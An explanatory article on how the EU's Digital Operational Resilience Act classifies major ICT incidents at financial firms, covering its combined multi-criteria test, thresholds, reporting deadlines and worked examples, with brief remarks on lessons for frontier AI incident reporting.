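# Multi-criteria classification of major ICT incidents under the EU's DORA, and what it offers for frontier AI incident thresholds

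## What is DORA, and what happens when an incident is called major?

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a European Union law on the risks that financial firms run by depending on computer systems, and it has applied since 17 January 2025. Its legal text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), obliges firms to manage those risks, test their systems, keep control over outside technology suppliers, and report serious failures to the public authority that supervises them. A firm must report an incident in its information and communication technology (ICT) only if the incident is "major". To decide this, the firm assesses several features of the incident together, such as how many clients it affected, how long it lasted and what it cost.

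### Who has to report, and what the EU was trying to fix

DORA covers 20 types of firm, which it calls financial entities, including banks, insurers, payment firms, investment firms, trading venues, pension funds, crypto-asset service providers, credit rating agencies and crowdfunding platforms. A 21st category covers suppliers of ICT services, such as cloud companies, but they do not count as financial entities and have no duty to report incidents under DORA. The law's preamble gives the number of financial entities in the Union as about 22,000. The law exempts some of the smallest firms, including insurance brokers below a certain size and pension institutions whose schemes have no more than 15 members in total.

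Before DORA, whether a firm had to report an incident depended on its country and the kind of licence it held. A 2016 EU cybersecurity directive applied to banks, trading venues and central counterparties (firms that stand between buyer and seller and guarantee the trade), but in practice only to those their governments had identified as essential. Banks and payment firms also had to report incidents under EU payments law. For many other firms, thresholds and vocabulary varied by country. A company with banking, payment and investment licences from three different authorities could face several sets of requirements for one failure in a system that all three businesses shared.

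This was a nuisance for firms, but the European Parliament and Council were also worried about gaps in what supervisors knew. Financial firms share so much infrastructure that a local failure can spread quickly to others, including across borders. If each country counts incidents in its own way, no authority has complete information on how often they happen or how bad they are, and in a large attack the authorities lose time comparing reports that do not match. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), the EU bodies for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets, had already asked in 2019 for a common approach to ICT risk in finance. DORA replaced the patchwork with one reporting framework for all 20 types of firm.

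The data still reflect the old differences. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) notes that banks and payment firms had been reporting major incidents since 2018, so they came to DORA with years of practice that other firms lacked. DORA also applies in the three European Economic Area countries outside the EU. It took effect in Liechtenstein in February 2025, Norway in July 2025 and Iceland in January 2026.

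### What counts as an incident, and as a major one

Under Article 3(8) of DORA, an ICT-related incident is an event, or a chain of connected events, that the firm did not plan and that compromises the security of its network and information systems. It must also harm the firm's services or the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data.

An ICT-related incident under DORA can be accidental or malicious. DORA defines a cyber-attack separately, as an ICT-related incident with a malicious cause. A faulty software update that takes down a bank's mobile app can be an incident, and so can a theft of customer records. Planned maintenance is not an incident, even if it inconveniences customers just as much, because the firm intended it.

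Article 3(10) defines a major incident as an ICT-related incident with a "high adverse impact" on the systems that support a firm's critical or important functions. Article 3(22) defines such a function as one whose disruption would materially damage the firm's financial performance, the soundness or continuity of its services, or its ability to keep meeting the conditions of its licence and its other duties under financial law. At a retail bank, processing payments would almost certainly qualify, unlike booking meeting rooms.

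Unlike other firms under DORA, banks, payment firms and e-money firms must also report major incidents that harm their payment services even when the cause has nothing to do with ICT. This rule was meant to bring all of the older payments reporting into DORA, so that these firms would not have to maintain two reporting systems.

The definition of a major incident sets no threshold for a "high adverse impact", so two firms could read it in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same three-hour outage.

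### Where the numbers come from

EU lawmakers filled the gap in stages. Article 18 of DORA lists the criteria, meaning the dimensions on which a firm must judge an incident:

- the clients, financial counterparts and transactions affected, and any damage to the firm's reputation
- how long the incident lasted, including the time for which services were down
- how far it spread geographically
- the loss of data
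- how critical the affected services were
- the economic impact

This list contains no thresholds. The European Parliament and Council told the ESAs to draft them, in consultation with the European Central Bank and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and empowered the European Commission to turn the draft into binding law. The result is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), or the Classification Regulation for short. It specifies what a firm must measure under each criterion and, for most criteria, sets a materiality threshold, the level at which the criterion counts as met. For economic impact, the threshold is costs and losses above €100,000. Article 8 contains the test that combines the criteria.

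Because numbers go out of date faster than principles, it helps that the Commission can revise a threshold without reopening DORA itself, although Parliament and the Council can object. Both regulations also bind firms directly in every member state. A directive would have left each country to write its own version into national law, which is roughly how the earlier patchwork came about.

The European Commission wanted the criteria to be simple and consistent across all 20 types of firm while respecting the differences between them. Those aims are hard to reconcile. A retail bank may have millions of clients and a securities depository only a few, so a test that suits one can easily be too strict or too loose for the other.

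The reporting deadlines come from another act, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025). The Commission published it on 20 February 2025 and it entered into force 20 days later, so for nearly eight weeks firms had to report major incidents under DORA without these deadlines in force.

### What the label sets off

The firm classifies its own incidents. It must keep a record of all of them, but it reports only the major ones to its supervisor, which DORA calls the competent authority. It must also report major incidents to senior management and the management body, usually the board, and explain the impact and the extra controls it will put in place.

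The supervisor then receives three reports on the same incident, each fuller than the last.

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it | What happened, how the firm discovered it, which criteria made it major, which countries it affected |
| Intermediate report | Within 72 hours of the initial notification | Type of incident, how it met the criteria, affected systems and business processes, temporary fixes, effect on clients' financial interests |
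| Final report | Within one month of the intermediate report, or of its latest update | Root causes, how and when the firm resolved the incident, costs and losses |

The European Commission staged the reports this way because supervisors need to hear quickly, while a firm in the middle of an outage needs to focus on dealing with it. The first notice therefore needs to include only the most important facts. The firm must submit the second report even if nothing has changed since the first, and must update it once normal business has resumed. If the firm later concludes that the incident was not major, it can reclassify it and tell the supervisor.

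The first notice is due within four hours of classifying the incident as major and within 24 hours of noticing it, but these limits interact a little oddly. Suppose a bank notices at 9:00 on Tuesday that its customers cannot log in. If it classifies the incident as major at 11:00, it must send the notice by 15:00. If it classifies the incident at 8:00 on Wednesday, it has one hour left, because the 24-hour limit runs out at 9:00. But if it does so at 10:00 on Wednesday, after the 24 hours have passed, a special rule for late classification gives it the full four hours, until 14:00.

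The 24-hour limit binds only a firm that classifies the incident within the first day, and the article on time limits sets no separate deadline for the classification itself. A firm could in principle gain time by delaying the classification, but it could not easily hide the delay, because the initial notification must state when the firm detected the incident.

If a reporting deadline falls on a weekend or a bank holiday, many firms may report by noon on the next working day. Banks, central counterparties and trading venues do not get this extra time for the first two reports, and supervisors can withdraw it from other firms that matter to the financial system as a whole. A firm that cannot meet a deadline must tell the supervisor before it passes and explain why.

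### Who else finds out

Under Article 19, the firm's supervisor passes the details of the report on to the relevant ESA and to national cybersecurity authorities. It also informs the European Central Bank if the firm is a bank, a payment institution or an e-money institution. If the incident threatens functions that the wider economy relies on, the supervisor also informs the resolution authorities, which deal with failing banks. The ESAs and the European Central Bank then assess whether the incident matters to supervisors in other member states, and alert them if it does. The European Commission ruled out any anonymisation at this stage, so a supervisor abroad sees the same level of detail as the firm's own. The public sees much less detail, in yearly ESA statistics that name no firms.

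In a March 2026 opinion, the European Central Bank (2026) described finance as being at the forefront of harmonised incident reporting. The ECB receives these reports, so its view may differ from that of the firms that have to write them.

The channel for these reports may soon change. The Commission has proposed a single reporting interface that would also receive DORA reports, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *The EU’s new Digital Omnibus*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported in October that national governments preferred one entry point in each country and that the European Parliament had not yet agreed its position.

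Article 19(3) of DORA requires a firm to tell its clients about a major incident only if the incident affects their financial interests. The firm must then inform them "without undue delay" after becoming aware of the incident, and tell them what it has done to limit the damage. The article sets no deadline in hours. An outage that delays salary payments would probably meet the condition. An intrusion into an internal system might not if no client stood to lose money, although the firm could still have to notify people under data protection law if the intruder reached their personal data.

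The supervisor must acknowledge each report and may offer the firm advice, including anonymised information about similar threats elsewhere. The firm remains responsible for handling the incident. DORA's chapter on incidents does not impose a penalty or a licence review just because an incident is classified as major.

### Combined tests and single cutoffs

All of these duties hang on one yes-or-no answer, and there is more than one way to build a rule that produces it.

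DORA classifies incidents as major using a combined test, under which an incident must meet several criteria together. It must affect critical services, and it must normally pass two further thresholds as well.

The alternative is a single cutoff, under which an incident qualifies when one measure of harm, such as deaths or money lost, passes a set level. An airline that charges extra only for suitcases over 23 kilograms uses a single cutoff, because weight alone determines whether the charge applies.

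Lawmakers face the same choice when they decide which incidents developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, must report. A cutoff based on deaths or money lost is simple to apply but can miss a serious failure that has not yet hurt anyone. A test that combines several criteria can catch such failures, but it requires more judgement and may produce more unnecessary reports.

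## How does the rule decide that an incident is major?

Under Article 8 of the Classification Regulation, an incident is major if it has affected critical services and either involves a malicious break-in that may lead to data losses or meets at least two of six materiality thresholds. Measuring an incident against the thresholds is harder than looking them up, because the firm often has to do it while its engineers are still working out what went wrong.

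Each firm judges only the effect on itself, so the same failure can be major for one firm but not for another. If a cloud supplier fails and several banks lose service, each bank applies the test separately and reports the incident only if it is major for that bank, as the European Supervisory Authorities explain.

### Events that never reach the test

The test applies only to ICT-related incidents, and national supervisors disagreed on whether phishing counts as one when it targets customers in their private lives. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, asked the ESAs about such cases, for example when a customer clicks on a link in a personal e-mail and a criminal gets into the customer's account. BaFin warned that if they counted as incidents, firms would have to report nearly all of them, because a criminal who logs in with stolen credentials has gained malicious access and may take data.

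The ESAs ruled most of these cases out in *Classification of phishing-attacks as a reportable major ICT-related incident*, an answer on the website of the European Banking Authority (EBA), the ESA for banking. Under this answer, phishing in a customer's private sphere is not an ICT-related incident unless it affects the firm's services, directly or through a supplier. The EBA (2026) announced the answer on 6 February, more than a year after DORA began to apply.

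If criminals phish a bank's employees and break into its systems, the bank can have an ICT-related incident and must apply the test. The same is true if a phishing campaign against customers grows large enough to affect the bank's services, though the ESAs gave no figure for how large.

### The critical-services condition

Under Article 6, an incident affects critical services if it does any of the following:

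- affects ICT services or systems that support the firm's critical or important functions
- affects financial services that require authorisation or registration, or that public authorities supervise
- involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems

Article 6 lists these three points without an "and" or "or" between them. AFME, an industry association for banks and other firms in Europe's financial markets, asked in April 2024 whether an incident had to meet all three. AFME argued that if one was enough, the point about authorised services would make almost every incident at a regulated firm major, and the volume of reports would make it hard to spot the incidents that threatened the wider financial system. The ESAs replied that one is enough. The EBA (2024) published their reply as *Critical Services Affected* on 11 December, about five weeks before DORA began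 to apply.

An incident that affects critical services is major only if it also involves malicious access or meets two thresholds, so AFME overstated the danger. But AFME was right that the critical-services condition excludes little. Taking deposits, making payments and executing trades for clients all count as critical because they require a licence, so almost any fault that a bank's customers notice will meet the condition.

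The condition mostly excludes failures in a firm's internal or peripheral systems. Suppose a bank's recruitment website is down for five days and the bank spends €150,000 replacing the software. The incident meets the thresholds for duration and cost, but it is not major, because no licensed service or important function depends on the website.

Austria's Financial Market Authority (FMA) treats critical services as the "basic condition". Firms that follow the FMA's *DORA* guidance check this condition before the thresholds.

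### The six thresholds

The European Commission turned the list in Article 18 of DORA into the critical-services condition and six criteria with thresholds. The financial counterparts in the first row are other financial firms that the firm has a contract with.

| Criterion | An incident meets the threshold if |
|---|---|
| Clients, financial counterparts and transactions | it affects more than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 of them, or more than 30% of the counterparts involved in the service, or more than 10% of its average daily transactions by number or value, or any client or counterpart that the firm judges relevant |
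| Reputational impact | the media have covered it, or different clients or counterparts have complained repeatedly, or the firm is likely to fall short of regulatory requirements, or it is likely to lose clients or counterparts with a material effect on its business |
| Duration and service downtime | it lasts more than 24 hours, or causes more than 2 hours of downtime in ICT services that support critical or important functions |
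| Geographical spread | it has an impact in two or more member states |
| Data losses | the harm to data has, or will have, an adverse effect on the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Economic impact | costs and losses have exceeded, or are likely to exceed, €100,000 |

Meeting any one condition in a row is enough to meet that row's threshold, and meeting several has no further effect. For example, an outage that affects every client and every transaction of a service still meets only one threshold.

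### The formula and its 16 routes

The whole test fits into one formula:

```
major = critical services affected
        AND (malicious access OR at least 2 of the 6 thresholds)
```

"Malicious access" here means a successful, unauthorised break-in that may result in data losses. It is a standalone trigger, which means it makes an incident reportable even if no further threshold is met. The Commission added it because an intrusion can be serious before any of its effects are visible. Malicious access is also one of the three ways an incident can affect critical services under Article 6, so a single break-in can satisfy both halves of the formula.

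An incident that involves no break-in must meet any two of the six thresholds, which gives 15 possible pairs. Adding the standalone trigger makes 16 minimal routes, meaning combinations in which every condition is needed for the incident to count as major.

The European Supervisory Authorities found that most major incidents in 2025 qualified mainly through the criterion for downtime and the criterion for effects on clients, counterparts and transactions.

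The standalone trigger in Article 9(5)(b) covers only malicious access "not covered by point (a)", and point (a) is the ordinary threshold for data losses. Read literally, this makes a break-in that might lead to data losses major without a second threshold, while one that has already damaged data badly enough to meet point (a) still needs one. The Commission can hardly have meant this, since it wrote in the preamble that malicious access to systems supporting critical or important functions should always count as major. The FMA leaves the exception out of its summary of the rule. A firm that relied on the literal reading would run a considerable risk that its supervisor would disagree.

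### Counting clients and transactions

A client can be a person or a company. The firm counts every client who could not use the service during the incident or was otherwise harmed by the incident. It also counts third parties whom the client's contract explicitly names as beneficiaries of the service. If a company insures its 500 employees under one policy, a failure at the insurer could add 500 people to the total.

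The percentage is a share of the clients who use the affected service, not of all the firm's clients. If a bank has two million customers but only 300,000 use its mobile app, then 10% means 30,000 people when the app fails.

The thresholds of 10% and 100,000 are alternatives because neither works well for firms of every size. An app with 20 million users could fail for 2 million of them without exceeding 10%, and a payment firm with 50,000 clients could lose service completely without reaching 100,000. The 10% threshold is easier to meet for services with fewer than one million users. Above that, the 100,000 threshold is easier, and for the app with 20 million users it amounts to only 0.5%.

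The European Commission aimed the absolute number mainly at larger firms and wanted to spare smaller ones a disproportionate burden. But the percentage threshold has no minimum number of clients, so a firm with 20 clients meets it when an incident affects three of them. The requirement to meet a second threshold protects such a firm from constant reporting.

Under the Commission's rule, an effect on a single relevant client or counterpart can also be enough to meet the threshold for affected clients and counterparts. The firm judges relevance by how far the effect on that client or counterpart would impair the firm's own business objectives, and by how the incident could affect market efficiency. This matters for firms such as central counterparties, for which losing the connection to one large bank may be more serious than losing contact with thousands of customers would be for a retail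 bank.

The firm compares the number or value of affected transactions with the daily average for the service. The Commission's definition of transactions includes payments, exchanges of securities, crypto-assets or commodities, and transfers of collateral, as long as they involve a monetary amount and at least one part takes place in the EU.

This threshold is closely linked to downtime because it is a share of a whole day's transactions. If a payment service runs around the clock and its transactions are evenly spread, 10% of a day's transactions take 2.4 hours. A complete outage therefore meets the downtime threshold after 2 hours and the transaction threshold about 24 minutes later, when its length alone makes it major. During busy hours, it would meet the transaction threshold sooner. A partial outage is much less likely to meet both thresholds, because most transactions still go through.

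A firm that cannot establish the actual figures must estimate them from comparable periods. If an outage hits on a Friday when many customers receive their salaries, the bank should use figures from the last such Friday, because an ordinary Sunday would give too low a number.

### When the clock starts and stops

Duration, which is distinct from downtime, runs from when the incident occurs until the firm resolves it. If the firm cannot tell when the incident occurred, it counts from detection. If it later learns that the incident began earlier, it counts from the first trace in its logs or other data. If it does not yet know when the incident will be resolved, it estimates the end time.

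An incident's duration is measured separately from its reporting deadlines. Suppose a bank discovers on Monday that a faulty program has been miscalculating interest for two months. The duration includes those two months, although the reporting deadlines do not start that far back. The incident therefore met the 24-hour threshold long before anyone knew about it, even though no service was ever down.

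Downtime starts when a service becomes fully or partly unavailable to clients, counterparts or other users, including the firm's own staff. It ends when the service is as good as it was before the incident, so it continues if only some customers have regained access.

A backlog extends the downtime, sometimes considerably. Suppose a fault occurs in a payment system at 8:00, payments stop at 9:00 and the system works normally again at 10:30, but the delayed payments do not all go through until 14:00. Without the backlog, the downtime would be an hour and a half, which is below the threshold. With it, the firm has to count from the start of the incident at 8:00 until the last delayed payment goes through at 14:00, which is six hours.

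### Which costs count

Under Article 7, the firm adds up the incident's direct and indirect costs. These include stolen money or assets for which it is liable, replacement software and hardware, overtime, contractual penalties, compensation to customers and lost revenue. Spending on lawyers, investigators and communication also counts.

The firm must leave out ordinary business costs, such as routine maintenance and insurance premiums, and the cost of improvements it makes after the incident. If a bank pays €60,000 in overtime and compensation and then spends €200,000 on a better backup system, the economic impact is €60,000. Without this exclusion, spending on improvements could push an incident over the threshold.

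Money that the firm recovers does not reduce the total. If an incident costs €120,000 and an insurer pays back €80,000, the firm still counts €120,000. It uses the data available when it reports and estimates the rest. An incident meets the cost threshold if its costs are *likely* to exceed €100,000, so the firm does not have to wait for the invoices.

Unlike the client threshold, the cost threshold does not vary with the size of the firm. A large bank can spend €100,000 on lawyers and overtime within days, while the same sum could be a serious loss for a small crowdfunding platform. Large firms will therefore meet this threshold more easily, and for them meeting it is weaker evidence that an incident was severe.

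### Criteria that depend on judgement

The reputation threshold contains no numbers. Article 2 sets no minimum audience for media coverage and does not define "media", so a short item in a local newspaper could count. It requires repeated complaints from different clients or counterparts but sets no minimum number. In each case the firm must also consider how visible the incident has become or is likely to become. This gives the firm some room to disregard a trivial mention, but also makes it easier for two firms to reach different conclusions.

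The geographical spread criterion covers only cross-border effects. A nationwide outage in Germany does not meet the threshold if its effects stay in Germany, but a much smaller one at a Luxembourg bank with customers in France and Belgium may meet it. The European Commission reasoned that the other criteria would capture the impact within one country. The firm considers clients and counterparts abroad, branches and other companies in its group, and, as far as it has the information, shared infrastructure and suppliers that could pass the problem on. Under Article 4, the firm must consider how significant the foreign impact is, but Article 9 sets no minimum.

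The phrase "data losses" is misleading, because data need not disappear. Article 5 covers four kinds of harm:

- **Availability:** the firm, its clients or its counterparts cannot get at or use the data, even temporarily.
- **Authenticity:** the incident has made the source of the data untrustworthy.
- **Integrity:** an unauthorised change has made the data inaccurate or incomplete.
- **Confidentiality:** an unauthorised person or system has gained access to the data.

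None of these meets the threshold unless it also adversely affects the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements. The threshold does not depend on the number of records, so a leak of 50 files could meet it and a leak of 50,000 could in principle fall short.

The criteria overlap, so one consequence can meet two thresholds. If a data leak leaves a firm unable to meet regulatory requirements, it meets the threshold for data losses. That inability is also one of the four conditions for reputational impact, so the leak is already major, even if no client has complained and the media have not reported it. The Commission acknowledged that the criteria are interdependent. Meeting two thresholds therefore does not always provide two separate pieces of evidence that an incident was serious.

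### Two invented incidents

The first incident is at a bank whose mobile app has 600,000 users. At 9:00 on a Tuesday, a faulty update locks out 48,000 of them, all with older phones. The bank repairs the app at 12:00. It spends €40,000, mostly on overtime and outside engineers.

The second incident is at another bank, which sells foreign currency to 40,000 business clients. A software error applies an outdated exchange rate to purchases by 2,000 of them. The bank notices and corrects the error within six hours of its start, tells the clients before any of them complain, and pays them €5 million in compensation, an average of €2,500 each.

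Both incidents affect licensed financial services, so both satisfy the critical-services condition. Neither involves a break-in, so each needs two thresholds.

| Criterion | Banking app | Currency error |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | No: 8% of users, about 2% of daily transactions, no relevant client | No: 5% of clients, under 10% of daily transactions by number and value, no relevant client |
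| Reputational impact | No: no press or repeated complaints so far | No: no press or complaints |
| Duration and service downtime | Yes: 3 hours of downtime | No: 6 hours, no downtime |
| Geographical spread | No: one country | No: one country |
| Data losses | No: no adverse effect on business objectives or compliance | No: records correctly show the rate applied |
| Economic impact | No: €40,000 | Yes: €5 million |
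| Major? | No, one threshold | No, one threshold |

### What would make the app failure major

The bank records the app failure but does not report it. The app is working again by Tuesday noon. On Wednesday afternoon a newspaper runs a story about the locked-out customers. The incident now meets the thresholds for both downtime and reputation, so it is major and the bank must report it, even though nothing has changed for the customers.

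A cautious bank might report earlier, because the European Supervisory Authorities describe reputational impact as including incidents that "could potentially be reflected" in the media. That is broader than Article 2's condition that the media have covered the incident. Complaints could also establish reputational impact before any media coverage, since a bank that locks out 48,000 people for three hours will probably receive many complaints.

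The bank's choice of denominator matters just as much. If only 400,000 of the 600,000 customers used the app, the 48,000 would be 12% of its users. The incident would then meet the client threshold and become major on Tuesday morning, as soon as downtime passed two hours.

There is also some doubt about whether the failure met the threshold for data losses. Customers could not see their balances in the app, and under Article 5 even a temporary loss of access to data counts. The bank concluded that this had no adverse effect on its business objectives. A stricter bank could conclude that the same three-hour failure did have such an effect, and it would then have met a second threshold.

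Now suppose that no newspaper covers the failure, but four months later the same fault takes the app down again, for 90 minutes and at a cost of €65,000. The second failure meets no threshold on its own. Under Article 8(2), however, a firm must treat repeated incidents as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, occur at least twice within six months and together pass the test. The two failures together are major because their combined cost of €105,000 meets the economic threshold and the first failure already met the downtime threshold.

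Firms must check for such patterns every month, except the smallest firms and some others under DORA's simplified rules. Article 8 does not specify whether a client who suffers both failures counts once or twice.

Estimates can also make an incident look major when it is not. If the bank had at first estimated that 70,000 users were locked out, nearly 12%, it would have had to classify the incident as major. Once its logs showed the true figure of 48,000, it could have reclassified the incident as non-major. The Commission's implementing rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 5 Reclassification of major ICT-related incidents* (2025), allow this only if the incident "at no time fulfilled" the criteria and thresholds, so the bank could not reclassify a major incident just because the newspaper later stopped covering it.

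### Why €5 million is not enough

The currency error costs €5 million, 50 times the economic threshold, but that is the only threshold it meets. The test gives no extra weight to exceeding a threshold by a wide margin, so €5 million counts the same as €100,001. An app failure with three hours of downtime and €101,000 in costs would be major because it meets two thresholds, even though it costs about a fiftieth as much.

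The result depends a good deal on luck, though. The bank has to correct the error within 24 hours of its *start*, and many software errors go unnoticed for longer than that. If this one had begun on a Friday evening and been discovered on Monday, it would have met the duration threshold and been major. A single newspaper article, repeated complaints or an impact on clients in a second member state would also have made it major. The bank also has to be confident that it still meets every regulatory requirement despite the error, which is not easy to conclude when the mistake cost clients €5 million.

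An expensive incident will therefore usually meet a second threshold eventually. The most likely exceptions are errors, for example in trading or currency exchange, that do their damage within minutes and that the firm corrects and pays for before anyone outside notices.

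## How does the rule treat incidents whose harm is not yet visible?

The Classification Regulation has three provisions for failures that have not yet done any harm a firm could measure. They cover break-ins, small incidents that share a cause, and threats that have not yet led to an incident.

### Break-ins with no known theft

Suppose a criminal steals an administrator's password and logs in to a bank's document server on a Monday. The security team notices on Thursday and shuts the intruder out. The logs record the login but not whether the intruder copied anything. No service went down, no client noticed, the bank sees no effect on its business or its compliance, and the investigation will cost about €30,000. The incident lasted more than 24 hours, so it meets the duration threshold but no other. If the rule required an incident to meet two thresholds, the bank would not have to report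 this one.

The incident is major anyway because of the malicious-access trigger. The break-in satisfies the critical-services condition under Article 6(c). Because it may result in data losses, it also meets the threshold in Article 9(5)(b), which is sufficient by itself under Article 8(1)(a). The bank can therefore classify the incident without first finding out what the intruder did between Monday and Thursday.

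The access must be successful, malicious and unauthorised. Blocked login attempts do not count, however many there are. Nor does an employee opening the wrong folder by accident, because there is no malicious intent, or a security tester breaking in with the bank's permission. A distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops responding, normally gives the attacker no access, so it is major only if it meets two thresholds, like any other outage.

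The condition that the access "may result in data losses" excludes little, because data losses include an unauthorised person reading confidential data. That can happen on almost any system that holds real information. An isolated test server containing only invented records might be an exception.

The European Commission explained in the preamble that many of the criteria may miss an intrusion, although any intrusion can harm the firm. It added that access to the systems behind a firm's critical functions can put other firms at risk.

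Industry objected that only real misuse of data should count. The objection has some merit, because an investigation may conclude after several weeks that the intruder took nothing, and by then the firm has briefed its board and sent its supervisor at least two reports. The firm cannot withdraw those reports by reclassifying the incident, since it may reclassify only if the incident never met the criteria. A break-in that could have led to data losses met the criteria even if no losses followed. The firm could reclassify if it turned out that nobody had broken in.

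The ESAs kept the wider rule in the draft they sent to the Commission because they reasoned that an intrusion can have serious consequences before anyone knows what they are. Their argument seems the better one, since a firm often cannot prove misuse until the stolen data turn up, and a capable intruder may delete the logs that would show it. If firms waited for proof, the supervisor would learn of the intrusion too late to warn other firms vulnerable to the same attack.

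The first year's data weaken this objection, because they give little sign that supervisors are receiving too many reports of harmless break-ins. The European Supervisory Authorities count only 10% of the major incidents in 2025 as related to cybersecurity, and that figure includes denial-of-service attacks, which don't require a break-in.

### Does a break-in at a peripheral system count?

The preamble and the articles of the Classification Regulation differ slightly on which systems are covered. Recital 10 describes malicious access to systems "that support critical or important functions", but Article 6(c) covers access to any of the firm's network and information systems.

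The difference matters for systems such as a bank's recruitment website. If a criminal breaks in and could have copied applicants' CVs, the incident is major under Article 6(c) and the trigger. It would probably not be major if the limit in recital 10 applied, because hiring is not a critical function.

In EU law, a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, which favours the broad reading. The ESAs' answer to AFME about Article 6, on the European Banking Authority's website, also supports that reading because it repeats Article 6(c) without narrowing it. But the ESAs did not discuss recital 10 or peripheral systems, so their answer does not settle the matter.

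The broad reading oddly requires the bank to report a ten-minute intrusion into its recruitment website but not a five-day failure of the same site. One defence is that intruders often enter through a neglected system and move on to a more important one. That defence is weak if the website has no connection to the rest of the bank's network, and the supervisor will then learn little from the report about the bank's ability to keep its services running.

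### Small failures that share a cause

Under Article 8(2), incidents that are too small to be major individually can count together as one major incident if they share an apparent root cause and occur within six months, as with the two failures of the banking app. The Commission's reason is that repeated failures can indicate serious weaknesses in how a firm manages incidents and risks.

A hypothetical payment firm has 80,000 clients. Its servers rely on security certificates, digital files that prove a server's identity and stop working on a set date. In March, a certificate expires on one server in the middle of the night, and in July another expires on a different server at noon. Neither outage reaches the press, brings repeated complaints or affects anyone abroad.

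| | March outage | July outage | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downtime | 3 hours: threshold met | 50 minutes | Threshold met |
| Clients affected | 1,000, or about 1% | 12,000, or 15%: threshold met | Threshold met |
| Transactions affected | 2% of the daily average | 6% of the daily average | 8%: not met |
| Costs | €10,000 | €20,000 | €30,000: not met |
| Major? | No | No | Yes |

Together, the two outages count as a major incident because each meets a threshold that the other does not. If the second certificate had expired in October, more than six months after the first, the firm would not have had to report either outage.

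The European Supervisory Authorities' *CP Draft RTS on classification of ICT incidents* (2023), open for consultation from June to September 2023, proposed a narrower rule under which incidents also had to be similar in nature and impact to count as recurring. The two certificate failures might not have qualified, since one was long and affected few clients while the other was short and affected many. The final rule drops this condition, which suits its purpose because one weakness in a firm's procedures can cause failures that look different to customers, depending on which system it affects and at what time of day.

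What remains is the shared cause, and a good deal depends on how the firm describes it. If the cause is "the certificate on this server expired", the two outages have different causes. If it is "nobody keeps track of when certificates expire", they have the same one. Recital 11 refers to a "similar" apparent root cause, but Article 8(2) requires the "same" one, so a firm that wanted to avoid reporting could describe each cause as narrowly as possible. The opposite extreme would not work either. In their final reports, firms choose from five broad categories of cause:

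- malicious actions
- process failure
- system failure or malfunction
- human error
- external events

If sharing one of these categories were enough, a firm would have to combine a failed hard disk with an unrelated software bug. Firms should probably combine two failures only when a single fix would have prevented both. For the payment firm, that fix would be a calendar of expiry dates.

Article 8(2) does not explain how to add incidents together either. Costs can simply be summed, but two 70-minute outages could count as 140 minutes of downtime, which is over the two-hour threshold, or as two separate outages that are each below it.

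The monthly check for recurring incidents requires firms to record the apparent cause of even minor failures, because a failure in March may turn out to matter in July. Checking monthly also makes the rule slow. If the payment firm checks on the first of each month, it may not connect the two outages until August.

The monthly check and the rest of Article 8(2) do not apply to microenterprises, which under DORA have fewer than 10 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Trading venues and some other market infrastructure cannot count as microenterprises, however small they are. The rule also exempts firms under DORA's simplified regime, such as small investment firms without close links to others and pension institutions with fewer than 100 members.

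Even an exempt firm must sometimes treat repeated failures as one incident, because DORA's definition of an incident includes "a series of linked events" and applies to firms of every size. If a server crashes four times in one morning while engineers try to repair it, the crashes are almost certainly a single incident, and the firm must judge their effects together from the start. The rule on recurring incidents matters mainly for failures that are weeks or months apart.

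The Commission adopted a similar rule for cloud companies, data centres, online marketplaces and other digital businesses outside finance. Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024), which reproduces that rule, sets the same conditions on cause and timing but requires the incidents together to meet the criterion for direct financial loss. DORA lets a firm's repeated incidents qualify through any combination of criteria that passes the full test. Two outages like those at the payment firm would not count as recurring at a cloud company, because they cost too little.

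### Threats that have not yet become incidents

DORA defines a significant cyber threat as one whose technical characteristics suggest that it could lead to a major incident. Here nothing needs to have gone wrong at the firm. Under Article 10 of the Classification Regulation, a threat is significant if it meets all of these conditions:

- It could affect the firm's critical or important functions, or could affect other financial firms, suppliers, clients or counterparts.
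- It has a high probability of materialising at the firm or at another financial firm.
- If it materialised, it could affect critical services, meet the threshold for clients, counterparts and transactions, or meet the threshold for geographical spread.

Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for a high probability. The firm must consider weaknesses an attacker could exploit, what it knows about the attacker's abilities and intentions, how persistent the threat is, and what it has learned from earlier incidents.

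Suppose a software company discloses a flaw in a product that lets employees work remotely, and criminals have already used the flaw against two banks. A third bank's payments staff use the same product, and no patch will be available until next week. The threat is very likely significant. It could remain significant even after the third bank installs the patch, because the probability of an attack on other financial firms also counts.

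If a criminal breaks into the bank's systems before the repair arrives, the threat becomes an incident, and the malicious-access trigger makes it major.

The bar is lower for potential impact than for actual incidents. A threat need only be capable of meeting one of the three points in the last condition, while an incident without a break-in must affect critical services and meet two thresholds. The ESAs' consultation draft set a stricter test, based on whether the threat could fulfil the conditions for a major incident. In the final version, any threat to a licensed service satisfies the last condition, because licensed services count as critical. Whether a threat qualifies therefore depends mostly on how probable the firm judges it to be.

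A firm must record significant cyber threats and, where applicable, tell clients who might be affected how they can protect themselves. Notifying the supervisor is voluntary, so a bank could be required to warn its clients about a threat but not its supervisor.

The voluntary approach may not last, because DORA requires the Commission to review it by January 2028. AFME's position paper *DORA Incident Reporting* (July 2026) argues that notification should stay voluntary. The association expects frontier AI to produce hundreds or even thousands of threats that need attention. It argues that requiring firms to report every one would overwhelm supervisors and take staff away from handling actual incidents. Supervisors could also face criticism if they received a warning and failed to pass it on before an attack spread. AFME concedes that firms reported few threats in 2025, but attributes this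 to their focus on compulsory duties in the first year.

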